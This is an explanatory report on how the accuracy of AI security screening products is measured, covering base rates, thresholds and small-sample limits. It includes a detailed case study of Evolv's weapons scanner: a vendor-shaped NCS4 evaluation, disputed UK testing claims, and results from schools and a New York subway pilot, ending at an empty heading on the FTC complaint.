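# Vendor accuracy claims and independent tests of AI security screening products

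## How the accuracy of a screening product is measured

AI security screening products monitor people, vehicles or sounds and alert a guard or police officer when their software finds a sign of danger. Walk-through scanners combine electromagnetic sensors with software that tries to tell a gun from a laptop, so that people can enter without emptying their pockets. Camera software looks for visible guns in live video. Gunshot detectors use networks of outdoor microphones and software that distinguishes gunshots from other bangs. License plate readers photograph passing cars, convert each plate to text and check it against a list of wanted vehicles. Face recognition compares a face with stored photographs. Vendors publish accuracy figures for all of these products, and disputes over the figures are mostly about what was measured and who measured it.

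Stadiums and concert halls have long screened their visitors, and police forces buy microphones, plate readers and face recognition. Schools and hospitals are newer customers. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reported that lawmakers in at least three US states were weighing bills to require weapons detection at the entrances of all public schools. No federal agency counts the schools that already use AI systems. In 2025 a veterans' hospital in Chicago signed a four-year contract, worth up to $1.3 million, for an AI scanner, according to Army Times' *VA hospitals pay for AI weapons scanners testers say are error prone* (2025). *AI in Airport Security* (Holden, Lane and colleagues, 2026), a guidebook for airports, covers face recognition and gunshot detection among other uses. School districts have no test laboratories, so they rely on figures produced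 by others when they buy.

### The basic measures

Every measure of accuracy compares a system's alerts with ground truth, which means independent knowledge of whether a threat was present. Testers have ground truth in a staged test because they handed out the guns themselves, but nobody has it at a stadium gate.

In an invented example, 10,000 people enter an arena on one evening, and 5 of them carry a gun. The scanner alerts on 95% of guns and on 4% of harmless people. The counts below are averages over many such evenings, so some are not whole numbers.

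| Measure | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | threats ÷ everything screened | 5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.05% |
| Detection rate (sensitivity) | threats that raise an alert ÷ all threats | 4.75 ÷ 5 = 95% |
| Miss rate | threats that pass without an alert ÷ all threats | 0.25 ÷ 5 = 5% |
| False alarm rate | harmless people who raise an alert ÷ all harmless people | 400 ÷ 9,995 = 4% |
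| Alert precision | correct alerts ÷ all alerts | 4.75 ÷ 405 = 1.2% |
| Overall accuracy | correct decisions ÷ everything screened | 9,600 ÷ 10,000 = 96% |

The guards stop about 405 people and find fewer than five guns, so roughly one alert in 85 is right. A vendor could still correctly advertise the scanner as 96% accurate, because nearly all of that 96% comes from harmless people who walked in without an alert. Overall accuracy is close to useless for rare threats, since even an unplugged scanner that never alarms would get 9,995 of the 10,000 decisions right and score 99.95%.

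Security Business' *Beyond the Checkpoint* (2026), a trade article by a sales manager at a technology supplier, describes guards who no longer screen 1,000 people and respond only to the one who needs attention. With a false alarm rate of 4%, they would respond to about 40 of the 1,000.

Whoever scores a test of a real product has to decide what counts as a threat. If a scanner alerts on a pocketknife, the scorer can record a detection or a false alarm, and the choice changes both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Calculating the false alarm rate also requires a count of all the harmless things the system screened. A scanner can count the people who walk through it, but nobody counts every firework and backfiring car in a city, so police can usually calculate only a gunshot detector's alert precision or its number of false alerts per day.

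### Why the base rate matters so much

Alert precision depends on the crowd as well as on the machine. With detection rate D, false alarm rate F and base rate b, the formula is:

alert precision = (D × b) ÷ (D × b + F × (1 − b))

A precision figure from a staged test does not apply to a building, because precision depends on the base rate. If a tester sends 100 volunteers through the arena's scanner and gives guns to 50 of them, the base rate is one half and the formula gives a precision of 96%. At the arena door, the same machine with the same settings has a precision of 1.2%. If only one entrant in 100,000 carries a gun, there are about 4,200 false alarms for each gun found.

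The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether US agencies should use polygraph tests to find spies among their employees. It estimated how many false positives to expect for each guilty person caught, and found that this number depended far more on the base rate, the share of those tested who are guilty, than on the test's quality or settings. In one calculation, a person who fails the test has an 81% chance of being guilty if half of those tested are guilty, but a 0.4% chance if one in 1,000 is. The council stressed that the same arithmetic holds for any diagnostic procedure of similar accuracy, so it applies to gun scanners as well as polygraphs.

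### The threshold

A scanner's software reduces the sensor readings to a signal that is strong for most guns and weak for most phones, but the two ranges overlap. The system raises an alert when the signal reaches a set threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold, the system catches more guns but also stops more harmless people, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both missed guns and false alerts requires a better test. The National Research Council states the general rule that, for a test of a given accuracy, any adjustment that reduces one kind of error always increases the other.

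The table below shows how the invented scanner performs at different thresholds. It uses a simple model in which the signals from armed people and from harmless people each follow a bell curve, with both curves equally wide. The National Research Council used the same model for its illustrations.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | False alarms per 10,000 people | Alert precision | Overall accuracy |
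|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86% | 1% | 100 | 4.1% | 99% |
| Middle (the original setting) | 95% | 4% | 400 | 1.2% | 96% |
| Low | 99% | 14% | 1,400 | 0.35% | 86% |

All three rows describe the same machine at different settings. The high setting has the best overall accuracy but misses 14 of every 100 guns, which is another reason to distrust overall accuracy.

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same setting. *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* (2000), by Phillips, Martin and two colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this point about fingerprint and face systems. A door can keep out every impostor by refusing everyone, or avoid turning away any rightful user by admitting everyone. Similarly, a scanner that alarms on every visitor detects 100% of guns. A vendor who quotes the detection rate from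 a low threshold with the false alarm rate from a high one is claiming a combination that the scanner can't achieve at any single setting.

A more sensitive setting catches more threats but also flags more innocent people, and sometimes no setting is acceptable. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, his statement as chair of the polygraph study, Fienberg (2002) gives the example of an agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A setting sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies also fails about 1,600 people, virtually all innocent. A setting that fails only about 40 innocent people catches just two spies, and the committee rejected both settings. Schools face a similar choice. Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant, told Blad that administrators can reduce false alarms by lowering the sensitivity, but the system may then miss the guns and knives they bought it to find. Installers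 also adjust detection settings for each site, according to Security Business, so a school's setting may differ from the one used to produce the published accuracy figure.

### What a small test can prove

If a tester carries a gun through a scanner 30 times and the scanner alerts every time, the detection rate in the test is 100%, but the true rate could be a good deal lower. A scanner that misses one gun in 20 would still alert all 30 times in about 21% of such tests (0.95 to the 30th power). One that misses one in 10 would do so in about 4%. Statisticians usually rule out a rate only when it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, which for 30 detections in 30 trials rules out miss rates above 9.5%. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the scanner misses fewer than about one gun in 10.

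A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. When an event has not happened in n trials, the upper limit on its true rate is about 3 ÷ n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. By this rule, a vendor needs about 300 detections in a row to show a miss rate below 1%.

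Official test methods can use too few trials to measure accuracy precisely. *Walk-Through Metal Detectors for Use in Concealed Weapon and Contraband Detection* (Paulter, 2003), a standard written for the US Justice Department, requires 50 consecutive detections and allows the result to be called a 100% probability of detection. A detector that passes could still have an actual miss rate of nearly 6%. The false alarm test uses only 25 passes with harmless objects, and the detector must stay silent in at least 20. A detector that alarms on exactly five could have an actual false alarm rate anywhere from about 7% to 41%.

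The standard does have strengths. The laboratory first looks for the object, angle and position that give the weakest signal, then runs the 50 trials with that combination. The standard also forbids any readjustment before the false alarm test, so both results come from the same setting, which the manufacturer chooses.

The 3 ÷ n rule applies only if the trials resemble the threats the scanner will have to detect in use. Thirty passes with the same pistol in the same pocket are nearly the same trial repeated, so they provide little evidence of whether the scanner would detect a smaller pistol at the bottom of a full backpack.

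### Why ordinary use seldom reveals misses

False alarms make themselves known, since a guard opens the bag and finds a laptop. A miss leaves no trace. The person with the gun walks in, watches the game and goes home, and the log shows an uneventful entry. Misses surface mainly through disaster or accident. Blad recounts how a Dallas student walked through a school's metal detectors in April 2024 and shot a classmate later that day. Had he kept the gun in his bag, nobody would have had reason to look back at the entrance. (School police blamed human error.)

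Medical statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias. It arises when investigators check the people who tested positive but few of those who tested negative. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example. Doctors scan 500 patients for cancer and find 100 abnormal scans. They biopsy 75 of these patients and confirm 50 cancers. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of them have cancer. Among biopsied patients alone, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if 5 in 40 patients with normal scans have cancer, all 400 should include about 50 with cancer, and the corrected detection rate is 57%.

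The corrected rate also depends heavily on a few biopsy results. If those 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the rate would be 87%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%.

An arena that searches only the people its scanner flags is in a worse position than these doctors. Every gun the guards find is one the scanner caught, so the records will show a detection rate of 100% however many guns get through. Randomly searching people the scanner clears could reveal misses in principle, but at the base rate in the invented example, guards would have to search about 38,000 of them to find one missed gun. The practical way to measure misses is to send testers through with guns, preferably without warning the staff.

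### Who ran the test

How much independence a buyer should insist on depends on how much harm a failure would do. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) advises government agencies to weigh the likelihood and severity of a failure against the expense of checking, and to choose testers accordingly. A missed gun at a school door can kill, and the school will rarely learn of a miss in any other way, so the case for outside testers is strong. The kinds of evidence below are ordered from least to most independent, not by how much each can reveal. An outside tester with poor records may learn less about misses than the vendor's own engineers know.

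The guide *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) classes a vendor's test of its own product as first-party assessment, meaning that the organization that supplies the product carries it out. Vendors know their machines best and can run thousands of trials, so chance need have little effect on their results. Their tests can show what a product is able to detect at a stated setting. The tests' weakness is that the vendor picks the guns, the settings and the results to publish. A vendor may also test on the examples it used to build the software. Phillips and colleagues warned that this measures only how well engineers can tune a system to one set of data.

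An outside laboratory that the vendor pays provides a second check and often uses better methods. It can confirm that the machine did what the report states, but whether it can show more depends on the contract. A test counts as independent here only if the vendor does not control its design, conduct or publication. This excludes tests in which the vendor chose the test objects, set the threshold or may withhold the report.

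A customer trial is a second-party assessment, run by someone with an interest in using the product. It measures false alarms well, because thousands of real students or fans pass through with their belongings, and it shows how long the queues get. It provides almost no evidence about detection unless the customer also sends in testers with weapons. Customers are also not neutral. For example, a superintendent who has already announced the purchase has a reason to want the product to pass.

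In an audit of field records, an outsider such as a city auditor or a university researcher checks what happened after past alerts. An audit can measure alert precision in real conditions, along with the staff time and needless stops that resulted from the alerts, but it is limited by gaps in the records. When police answer an alert and find nothing, the auditor may be unable to tell a false alarm from a real event that left no evidence. The auditor can identify events the product missed only if a separate source, such as emergency calls or hospital admissions, recorded them.

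A government test can meet the conditions set by Phillips and colleagues: an independent group designs and runs it, the systems face data they have never seen, and the testers publish enough detail for others to repeat the work. Every vendor can take the same test, and the testers can report both error rates. But a laboratory result applies only to the version the vendor submitted and the conditions the testers chose, so Phillips and colleagues distinguish tests of a technology from operational tests of one system in one building. The National Safe Skies Alliance, a non-profit that receives funding from the Federal Aviation Administration, does operational testing. According to Holden and colleagues, it evaluates security equipment at individual airports and, in a separate program, tracks how airport-owned equipment performs over its working life.

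## The paid test of Evolv's weapons scanner

Evolv Technology, a company in Waltham, Massachusetts, sells a walk-through scanner called Evolv Express to stadiums, theme parks, hospitals and schools. In March 2022 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, published a white paper that gave the scanner an overall score of 2.84 out of 3.00. Peter George, then Evolv's chief executive, told investors that no other fast walk-through scanner had scored higher. Buyers seldom get outside evidence about these scanners, and the white paper looked like such evidence to school districts that had no laboratory to run their own tests.

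Evolv paid for the exercise, drafted its criteria and marked up the white paper through at least 14 drafts. The main account is *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, which is based on more than 1,000 pages of documents obtained by its publisher, IPVM, a subscription publication about security equipment. IPVM is one of Evolv's harshest critics, so its conclusions call for some caution. The test results are better supported. *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*, a 2022 BBC News report, drew on the same documents, and Evolv did not dispute the results when the BBC asked about them.

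### Payment and criteria

NCS4 calls these tests "operational exercises." Security practitioners watch a product in use at a public event and rate it against a list of requirements. NCS4 publishes a white paper to help venue managers choose what to buy. The vendor pays a fee. The documents do not give the amount, but two people who knew the costs told IPVM it was about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two luncheons at a listed price of $10,000 each. Daniel Ward, the NCS4 director in charge of the exercise, had invited Evolv to sponsor a conference in May 2021. The two sides were still discussing sponsorship on March 7, 2022, three weeks before publication.

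A paid test can still be sound if readers know about the fee and the tester stays in control. The white paper mentioned neither the fee nor the luncheons. NCS4's website did not describe the exercises as a service offered to vendors until after IPVM began asking questions.

Evolv also had a large say in the criteria for success. On July 12, 2021, NCS4 emailed the company a template for the list of requirements. Evolv sent back a first draft three weeks later, revised it several times and delivered the final version the day before the test. In August, Ward told Evolv that the list was "a bit on the short side" and encouraged the company to "showcase anything you find yourself frequenting during demos." When NCS4 asked whether to include the scanner's fever check, Evolv declined. IPVM found no email in which NCS4 objected to Evolv's design of the criteria.

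These choices limited what the test could show. NCS4's detection requirements usually set a rate the product must reach, but the knife requirement for Evolv had none, as IPVM reported in a companion article on the unpublished results. The evaluators also did not test laptops, tumblers or umbrellas, although such items had a reputation for setting off the scanner. A school principal could therefore learn little from the white paper about the false alarm rate to expect when hundreds of students arrive with laptops.

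The test took place in Columbus, Ohio. IPVM gives the date as October 27, 2022, which cannot be right, because the white paper came out seven months earlier. The year must have been 2021, since the emails about criteria date from that summer, NCS4 circulated draft results that December, and BBC News reported in 2022 that Evolv had agreed to the test "last year."

### What the evaluators found

NCS4 and Evolv ended up with two versions of the report. NCS4 published one, and Evolv controlled access to the other.

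| Result | Figure | In the public version? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.84 out of 3 | Yes |
| Average of eight weapon detection tests | 2.7 out of 3 | Yes |
| Score for knives | 1.3 out of 3 | No |
| Detection rate, all knives | 53% | No |
| Detection rate, some knives | 0% | No |
| Detection rate, micro-compact pistols | 92% | No |

The evaluators wrote in the private version that the scanner was "incapable of detecting every knife" at the sensitivity they observed, and recommended "full transparency to potential customers." According to IPVM, the knife tests used one of the scanner's highest sensitivity settings, so a venue using a lower one should not expect to catch more knives than the evaluators did.

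BBC News reports that the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walkthroughs, a detection rate of 58% compared with IPVM's 53%. Ten misses in 24 make 42%, but no whole number of detections in 24 makes 53%. The two outlets must therefore have counted different trials or averaged them differently, but neither explains the difference.

Twenty-four walkthroughs cannot pin down a miss rate. Ten misses are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 63%. They are still ample evidence of a problem. A scanner that missed one large knife in ten would miss ten or more out of 24 only about once in 20,000 such tests. A small test is much better at exposing a poor detection rate than at proving a good one. (Both calculations assume that every walkthrough had the same chance of a miss. Some knives in fact got through every time, so the overall rate depends heavily on which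 knives the testers brought.)

The pistol result is harder to judge. The scanner detected 92% of micro-compact pistols, missing about one in 12. An evaluator noted that it had detected all of them before the testers introduced "additional rigors." IPVM infers that the rate in the harder trials was below 92%, which follows if the 92% covers all the trials. IPVM does not report the number of trials. It also asserts that a conventional metal detector would catch such a pistol virtually every time, but gives no test data for the comparison.

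### How the average hid the knives

The public version averaged the scores from eight detection tests, each for a different category of weapon, into a single 2.7. If knives scored 1.3, the other seven tests must have averaged about 2.9. A reader who saw only the 2.7 would think the scanner did well in every category with minor weaknesses, but in the private scores it did very well on most weapons and badly on knives. A school may care more about knives than about several of the other categories.

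The overall score diluted the knife result further, because each of the eight detection tests had the same weight as each of the other requirements. Many of these were trivial, and IPVM lists several on which Evolv earned a perfect 3:

- "Visual Indicator" and "Function," which the scanner could satisfy if its red and green lights and basic software worked.
- "Settings Visibility," meaning that users could see the settings.
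- "Post-Event Summary and Analysis," which required an email to arrive after the scanner detected a weapon.
- "Statistics" and "System Statistics," two nearly identical requirements that users be able to view the system's figures.
- "Connectivity," which required a red icon on the tablet when the connection failed.

Easy items can obscure a failure in the average score. A product that scores 3.0 in nine categories and 1.3 in the tenth averages (9 × 3.0 + 1.3) ÷ 10 = 2.83, almost exactly what NCS4 published. With 20 categories, a scanner could miss every knife, score zero in that category and 3.0 in the rest, and still average 2.85. A score of *s* in one of *n* equally weighted categories lowers a perfect average by (3 − *s*) ÷ *n*, so each easy category added makes a failure less visible. Ward's suggestion that Evolv lengthen the list with features from its demonstrations would have tended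 to raise the score, whatever he intended.

Venues have reason to check the lights and the connection, because a guard who cannot see an alert will not act on it. But a working status icon does not make up for an undetected knife, so the two do not belong in the same average. A buyer would learn more from a checklist for the features and a separate detection rate for each class of weapon.

### From first draft to publication

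NCS4 circulated its draft in December 2021. Richard Abraham, the Evolv vice president who managed the exercise for the company, replied that "the results appear lower than expected" and asked for a discussion. On January 18 Evolv sent a spreadsheet in which it called several scores "a bit low" and argued that the scanner had fully met the requirements. The next day it began marking up the white paper. According to BBC News, an Evolv employee struck out the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected," the remark that the scanner could not detect every knife, and the 1.3 score.

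On January 24 Evolv returned two drafts, one to publish and one to keep private. More versions followed through February. IPVM found that in one of them Abraham changed a warning that umbrellas and similar objects "will" produce false alerts to say they "may." Someone also shortened the description of the test knives, which had given a range of blade lengths in earlier drafts, to "knives." The final white paper had fewer than half its original pages.

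Abraham deleted one score altogether after Evolv objected. The December draft had given Evolv a score of 2.0 for a requirement called "Sensitivity Setting What-If Analysis," which the company said it had fully met. The published version lists "N/A" instead. NCS4 resisted at least once. The day before publication, Dana Loof, Evolv's chief marketing officer, asked whether NCS4 could delete a mediocre 2.3 for the scanner's audible alarm, but NCS4 left it in.

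By then the two organizations were preparing the publicity together. NCS4 cleared social media posts with Evolv, and they worked out how to explain why NCS4 was letting Evolv withhold information from the public. When IPVM asked NCS4 about this the next day, it received an almost identical explanation. On the day of publication, Abraham wrote on Evolv's website that the results provided validation from "a trusted, fully independent third party."

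The documents do not support that description. Evolv largely wrote the criteria and held back the detailed results, so the exercise was not independent in its design or its publication, even if the evaluators rated what they saw with complete honesty. (Evolv's undisclosed help with the design, its work to remove negative findings and the luncheons later became part of a US Federal Trade Commission complaint, according to Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*.)

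### How Evolv and NCS4 replied

Loof told IPVM that Evolv had only commented and asked questions, as is standard in these exercises, and that "no requests for changes were ever made" to the scores. She said that NCS4 kept the source document and judged each comment on its merits, and that the individual evaluators approved any change to their feedback. She said the only departure from the usual process was producing a public and a private version. She added that journalists should treat security screening differently from video surveillance and consult people with long experience of keeping weapons out of venues.

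Evolv returned to the subject in a February 2024 press release that answers its critics point by point. Evolv (2024) stated that every company in the NCS4 program has to pay, that it did not change the results, and that customers and serious prospective customers can see the complete report on request. The company also offers them a 90-minute briefing on the report.

Stacey Hall, NCS4's executive director, defended the process, saying it had proved effective in informing vendors and practitioners. She denied that Evolv had edited the report directly and said the "track changes" feature had served only to collect feedback. According to Hall, NCS4 had not changed any individual rating, including those Evolv considered low. It had removed the what-if score because the evaluators gave no feedback on it and, after consulting them, NCS4 decided they had not observed it adequately. She said that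 NCS4 does not endorse products and that vendors take an active part in its exercises, including by approving the criteria. An exercise lets people observe a product at low risk and note its strengths and the areas that need work. Because it lacks the controls needed for validation, she said, the white papers are "not research output or a validation of capabilities."

Much of this is consistent with the documents. Nobody appears to have raised the 1.3 for knives, which remained in a version that the public never saw, and an average can mislead even if no score is altered. Loof's denial is harder to accept because her own email asked NCS4 to delete a score. It holds only if deleting a score is different from changing it. NCS4's explanation for the what-if item also fits badly with its first draft, which said that the evaluators had observed the requirement and listed ratings from all three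 of them. Several other items without written feedback kept their scores.

Hall's last point is the most damaging to Evolv because the company had told investors and customers that the exercise validated its technology, but the organization that ran the exercise later said that it could not validate anything.

### Would publishing the rates help attackers?

Evolv defends the two versions mainly by arguing that a full public report would give attackers "a blueprint" for getting past the scanner. In an open letter to IPVM in March 2024, Evolv (2024) quoted John Pistole, a former deputy director of the FBI, on the man who carried a bomb onto a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. Pistole said al-Qaeda had learned from online research that most airport checkpoints could not detect that type of bomb. Evolv also wrote that it had told its customers what the scanner can and cannot do because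 they need the information to run it, and that the public does not need it.

Part of this argument is sound. A list of the knives that the scanner never detected, with the settings in use at the time, would help attackers choose a weapon, and buyers do not need it to be public. But an attacker cannot learn from a detection rate which knife to bring or how to carry it. BBC News published the 42% miss rate and withheld the types of knife, so readers learned that the scanner had a serious weakness without learning how to exploit it.

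Publishing even a detection rate alone could do some harm. Scanners deter people partly because people believe they work, and a student who reads that the scanner catches only about half of knives may decide to risk bringing one. (A rate of 92% for small pistols should have the opposite effect.) But a school that knows the rate can search bags or buy something else, and it would have no reason to do either if it believed the scanner caught everything. Parents, students and concertgoers are also exposed to the risk, and they cannot ask Evolv for a briefing.

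The security argument also fails to explain several of the edits. An attacker gains nothing from knowing the score for an alarm sound or that umbrellas will set off the scanner. Evolv could also have maintained secrecy without exaggerating, by declining to discuss what its scanner detects. Instead, George said publicly that the company had signatures for "all the weapons that are out there." He later defended the lack of detail in Evolv's marketing as a "delicate balance" between educating customers and informing bad actors, according to BBC News' 2023 report *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. A claim to detect all weapons is hard to reconcile with educating customers, because it misinforms them as well as bad actors.

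Private disclosure works only if every buyer receives and understands it. In 2023 the BBC asked Evolv whether it had told schools about the knife results, and Evolv did not answer. ASM Global, which owns Manchester Arena, would not tell the BBC whether it had received the private findings. Evolv shares the private report under a nondisclosure agreement, so a school official who reads it may be unable to repeat the results at the public meeting where the board votes on the purchase.

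A vendor could publish rates without methods. For each broad class of weapon, the public version would need the detection rate, the number of trials and the false alarm rate at the same setting. It could leave out the models, the positions on the body and the setting. A class average has the same flaw as NCS4's overall score, on a smaller scale, because the 53% average for knives includes some that the scanner never detected. The vendor could fix this by also publishing the lowest rate in each class, without identifying the object. To compare products, testers would need to use the same objects for each, and standards bodies have done some of the work. A 2022 standard for walk-through metal detectors from ASTM, an international standards organization, describes tests with stand-in objects instead of real weapons.

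### The claim of UK government testing

Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the government's technical authority on physical security, has a test method for scanners of this type. NPSA's *Discriminative Metal Detection Systems Test Method* lets buyers compare products but sets no minimum performance, so a vendor can truthfully say that its scanner has undergone the test but not that it passed. Buyers judge from the results whether a scanner suits their site.

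In 2022, Evolv told BBC News that a UK government body, the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, had tested its technology. The Home Office refused to confirm or deny the testing. Evolv's press release of February 20, 2024, then named NPSA among the testers who had found Express "highly effective at detecting firearms and many other types of weapons." Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that the BBC found that NPSA does not do this kind of testing. Evolv said that it had changed the wording after a discussion with NPSA "to better reflect the process taken."

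In the amended release, Evolv stated that Metrix NDT, a British company it had commissioned, had "tested and validated" the scanner against NPSA's standards. Metrix NDT told the BBC that it had tested the scanner but that it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system," because judging the results was outside its remit. The release still contains the word "validated" and still states that all the third-party tests found the scanner highly effective. According to *Evolv scanners in question* (Eliaçık, 2024), the company said in March 2024 that it would "deeply regret" it if any of its past statements had caused confusion or seemed to generalize its capabilities.

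Other vendors have since described NPSA's method more carefully. Thruvision's *UK Government NPSA testing update*, a July 2026 announcement by a rival scanner maker, states that the test is not pass/fail and that NPSA does not endorse products. It adds that NPSA is confident the results accurately reflect the system's performance, and that security professionals and interested buyers can see them. A government body vouches for the figures, but members of the public, such as parents and concertgoers, still cannot see the details or the rates. Buyers of Evolv's scanner had no such government assurance about the NCS4 report.

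Evolv has also changed how it presents its evidence. A later Evolv web page about outside testing lists Metrix NDT separately as a tester that Evolv commissioned, and Evolv shares the Metrix report under a nondisclosure agreement. The independent testers on the page include a Department of Homeland Security laboratory and the National Safe Skies Alliance, but not NCS4. Authorized buyers can request the laboratory's and the Alliance's reports directly from those organizations.

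## Evolv's scanners in use, and the FTC case

Evolv Technology (2026) reports that its systems have scanned more than 4.5 billion people since 2019. Data from that many scans could reveal far more than a one-day exercise, but little of it is public. The public record consists mainly of reports of a few stabbings, figures from a few customers, and a complaint that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, filed against the company in November 2024.

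### How the scanner works and what Evolv promised

Visitors walk between two sensor posts without stopping. The posts generate low-frequency electromagnetic fields, which metal objects disturb. According to Ferguson, the scanner uses these fields to detect the size, shape and composition of whatever a person is carrying. Software then classifies each object as harmless or a possible weapon. Evolv's chief scientist has said that patterns of metal content and shape help identify objects such as phones and keys.

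This works only if weapons produce patterns that ordinary belongings do not. IPVM's *Why We Believe Evolv Express Is Not Actually Intelligent* argues that the scanner has trouble distinguishing small knives from phones and guns from laptops. The customer chooses a sensitivity setting on a scale that, by the time of the article, ran from A to G. According to IPVM, the lower settings catch guns but also alarm on many laptops and miss smaller knives, while the higher settings begin to alarm on many phones.

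Evolv advertised that visitors could pass through its Express scanner without "stopping, removing coats or backpacks, or emptying pockets." According to the FTC, the company also claimed that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, screen people faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labor costs by 70%. The BBC quoted Peter George, then chief executive, as saying in 2021 that the scanner could recognize "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives." The company told investors that the scanner alerted only when someone had a weapon.

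Taken literally, these claims mean a detection rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of zero. Evolv offers a range of settings, which suggests that no setting achieves both, since a scanner that could always tell weapons from harmless objects would need only one.

The labor claim depends on the false alarm rate, because a guard has to check everyone who sets off an alert. If half of 1,000 arriving students set off alerts, the guards make 500 checks, and replacing the metal detectors has saved the school little or no work.

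### The knife in Utica

In October 2022 a student at Thomas R. Proctor High School in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in his backpack through the school's Evolv scanners and later attacked a classmate with it, according to the police account in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. The FTC says the knife was seven inches long. The classmate, Ehni Ler Htoo, needed surgery on his hand.

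School officials responded by raising the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Gizmodo, citing the FTC's court filing, reported that this was double the earlier rate. The scanner was therefore already stopping about a quarter of harmless students when it missed the knife, so a low sensitivity setting chosen to keep the line moving can't fully explain the miss. At the higher setting, if one student in 1,000 carried a weapon and the scanner caught every one, only about one alert in 500 would be correct. Guards who find nothing in hundreds of searches will probably become less careful.

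One missed knife refutes a claim to detect all weapons, but it doesn't show how many knives the scanner misses, because nobody knows how many others students carried past it. The superintendent at the time told the BBC, "It truly, truly does not find knives." The district set aside its $3.7 million system and bought much cheaper conventional metal detectors, according to Louisville Public Media's *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS’ new weapons detectors* (2023).

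In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting intended to catch more knives. The FTC describes it as a way to reduce false positives, which must be a mistake, because the agency also reports Evolv's warning that false alarms would increase. Evolv also told customers that the scanner would still miss some knives and that they might need more staff. It advised schools to add conveyor belts and other measures so that staff could divert harmless items by hand, which would make the system similar to a traditional checkpoint but much more expensive.

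### Rockford and other schools

The school district in Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. District data in NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* show that the scanners detected five knives and repeatedly gave false alerts on laptops and similar devices. The station doesn't report the number of false alerts or the number of students scanned, so the scanners' alert precision and false alarm rate cannot be calculated. The scanners may also have missed knives, so five is only the minimum number that students brought.

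These detections still count in the scanner's favor. It kept five knives out of classrooms, or at least alerted an adult to them, and a school with no screening would probably have found few or none. Rockford's data can't show whether conventional detectors would have found the same five, or eight, for less money, because the district didn't run any alongside the scanner for comparison.

NBC Chicago also lists stabbings at schools in Columbus, Ohio, in April 2023 and in Buffalo, New York, in September 2024, both after Evolv scanners had arrived in the districts. These incidents are weaker evidence of a miss than the Utica case, because a student can bring a knife in through a side door, or a guard can wave someone through after an alert. To count an incident as a miss, an investigator has to establish that the weapon went through a working scanner that did not alert.

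### The New York subway pilot

The best numbers come from New York City, where Mayor Eric Adams had police try the scanners at 20 subway stations over 30 days in the summer of 2024. The police department released the results in a four-sentence statement, which ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* summarizes. In 2,749 scans, officers recorded 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns.

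The table assumes that each knife caused one alert and that each scan was of a different person.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 118 ÷ 2,737 people without a knife | 4.3% |
| Alert precision, if every knife counts as a threat | 12 ÷ 130 alerts | 9% |
| Alert precision, if only guns count | 0 ÷ 130 alerts | 0% |
| Detection rate for knives | 12 ÷ unknown number of knives | unknown |
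| Detection rate for guns | 0 ÷ unknown number of guns | unknown |

The 9% may overstate how well the scanner performed. Police declined to say whether the 12 knives were illegal or were tools, such as pocketknives, that riders may carry. If all 12 were legal tools and are counted as harmless, every alert was false and the false alarm rate was 4.7%.

A false alarm rate of 4.3% is far below Utica's 50%. Students carry laptops and binders that many subway riders don't, and the scanners' sensitivity may also have been different, so neither figure represents the product in general. The subway carries millions of riders a day, and even at the lower rate, police would have to resolve about 43,000 false alarms for every million people scanned.

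Headlines focused on the pilot's failure to find any guns. Police did not know whether any of the 2,749 people screened were armed, so the result does not show that the scanners missed a gun. It would be unsurprising from either a good scanner or a bad one. If one rider in 2,000 carries a gun, the same rate as in the hypothetical arena, a perfect scanner would find none in about 25% of pilots this size, and a scanner that misses half of all guns would find none in about 50%. If only one rider in 10,000 is armed, the figures are 76% and 87%.

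By the 3 ÷ n rule, the result shows with 95% confidence that the scanner would find a gun on fewer than about one rider in 900. That limits the detection rate multiplied by the share of riders who were armed, but the pilot cannot separate the two. A scanner that detects every gun when one rider in 1,000 is armed would find guns as often as one that misses half of them when one rider in 500 is armed. The people scanned may also have been unrepresentative, because riders could refuse a scan and those carrying guns had the strongest reason to. Police did not say how many, if any, refused.

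The knife count also leaves out any knives the scanners missed. If Express caught 58% of them, the rate suggested by BBC News' figures for large knives in the NCS4 exercise, about nine more went through undetected. That estimate is only illustrative, because the subway knives were probably different from the test knives.

The Legal Aid Society, which provides lawyers to poor New Yorkers, called the pilot "objectively a failure." It has a reasonable argument on cost and inconvenience, although police also didn't release the number of officers each scanner needed or the time each screening took. Adams had presented the scanners as a deterrent, and a count of seized weapons can't measure deterrence either. Police had not signed a contract with Evolv when they last commented before releasing the results.

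### The FTC's complaint

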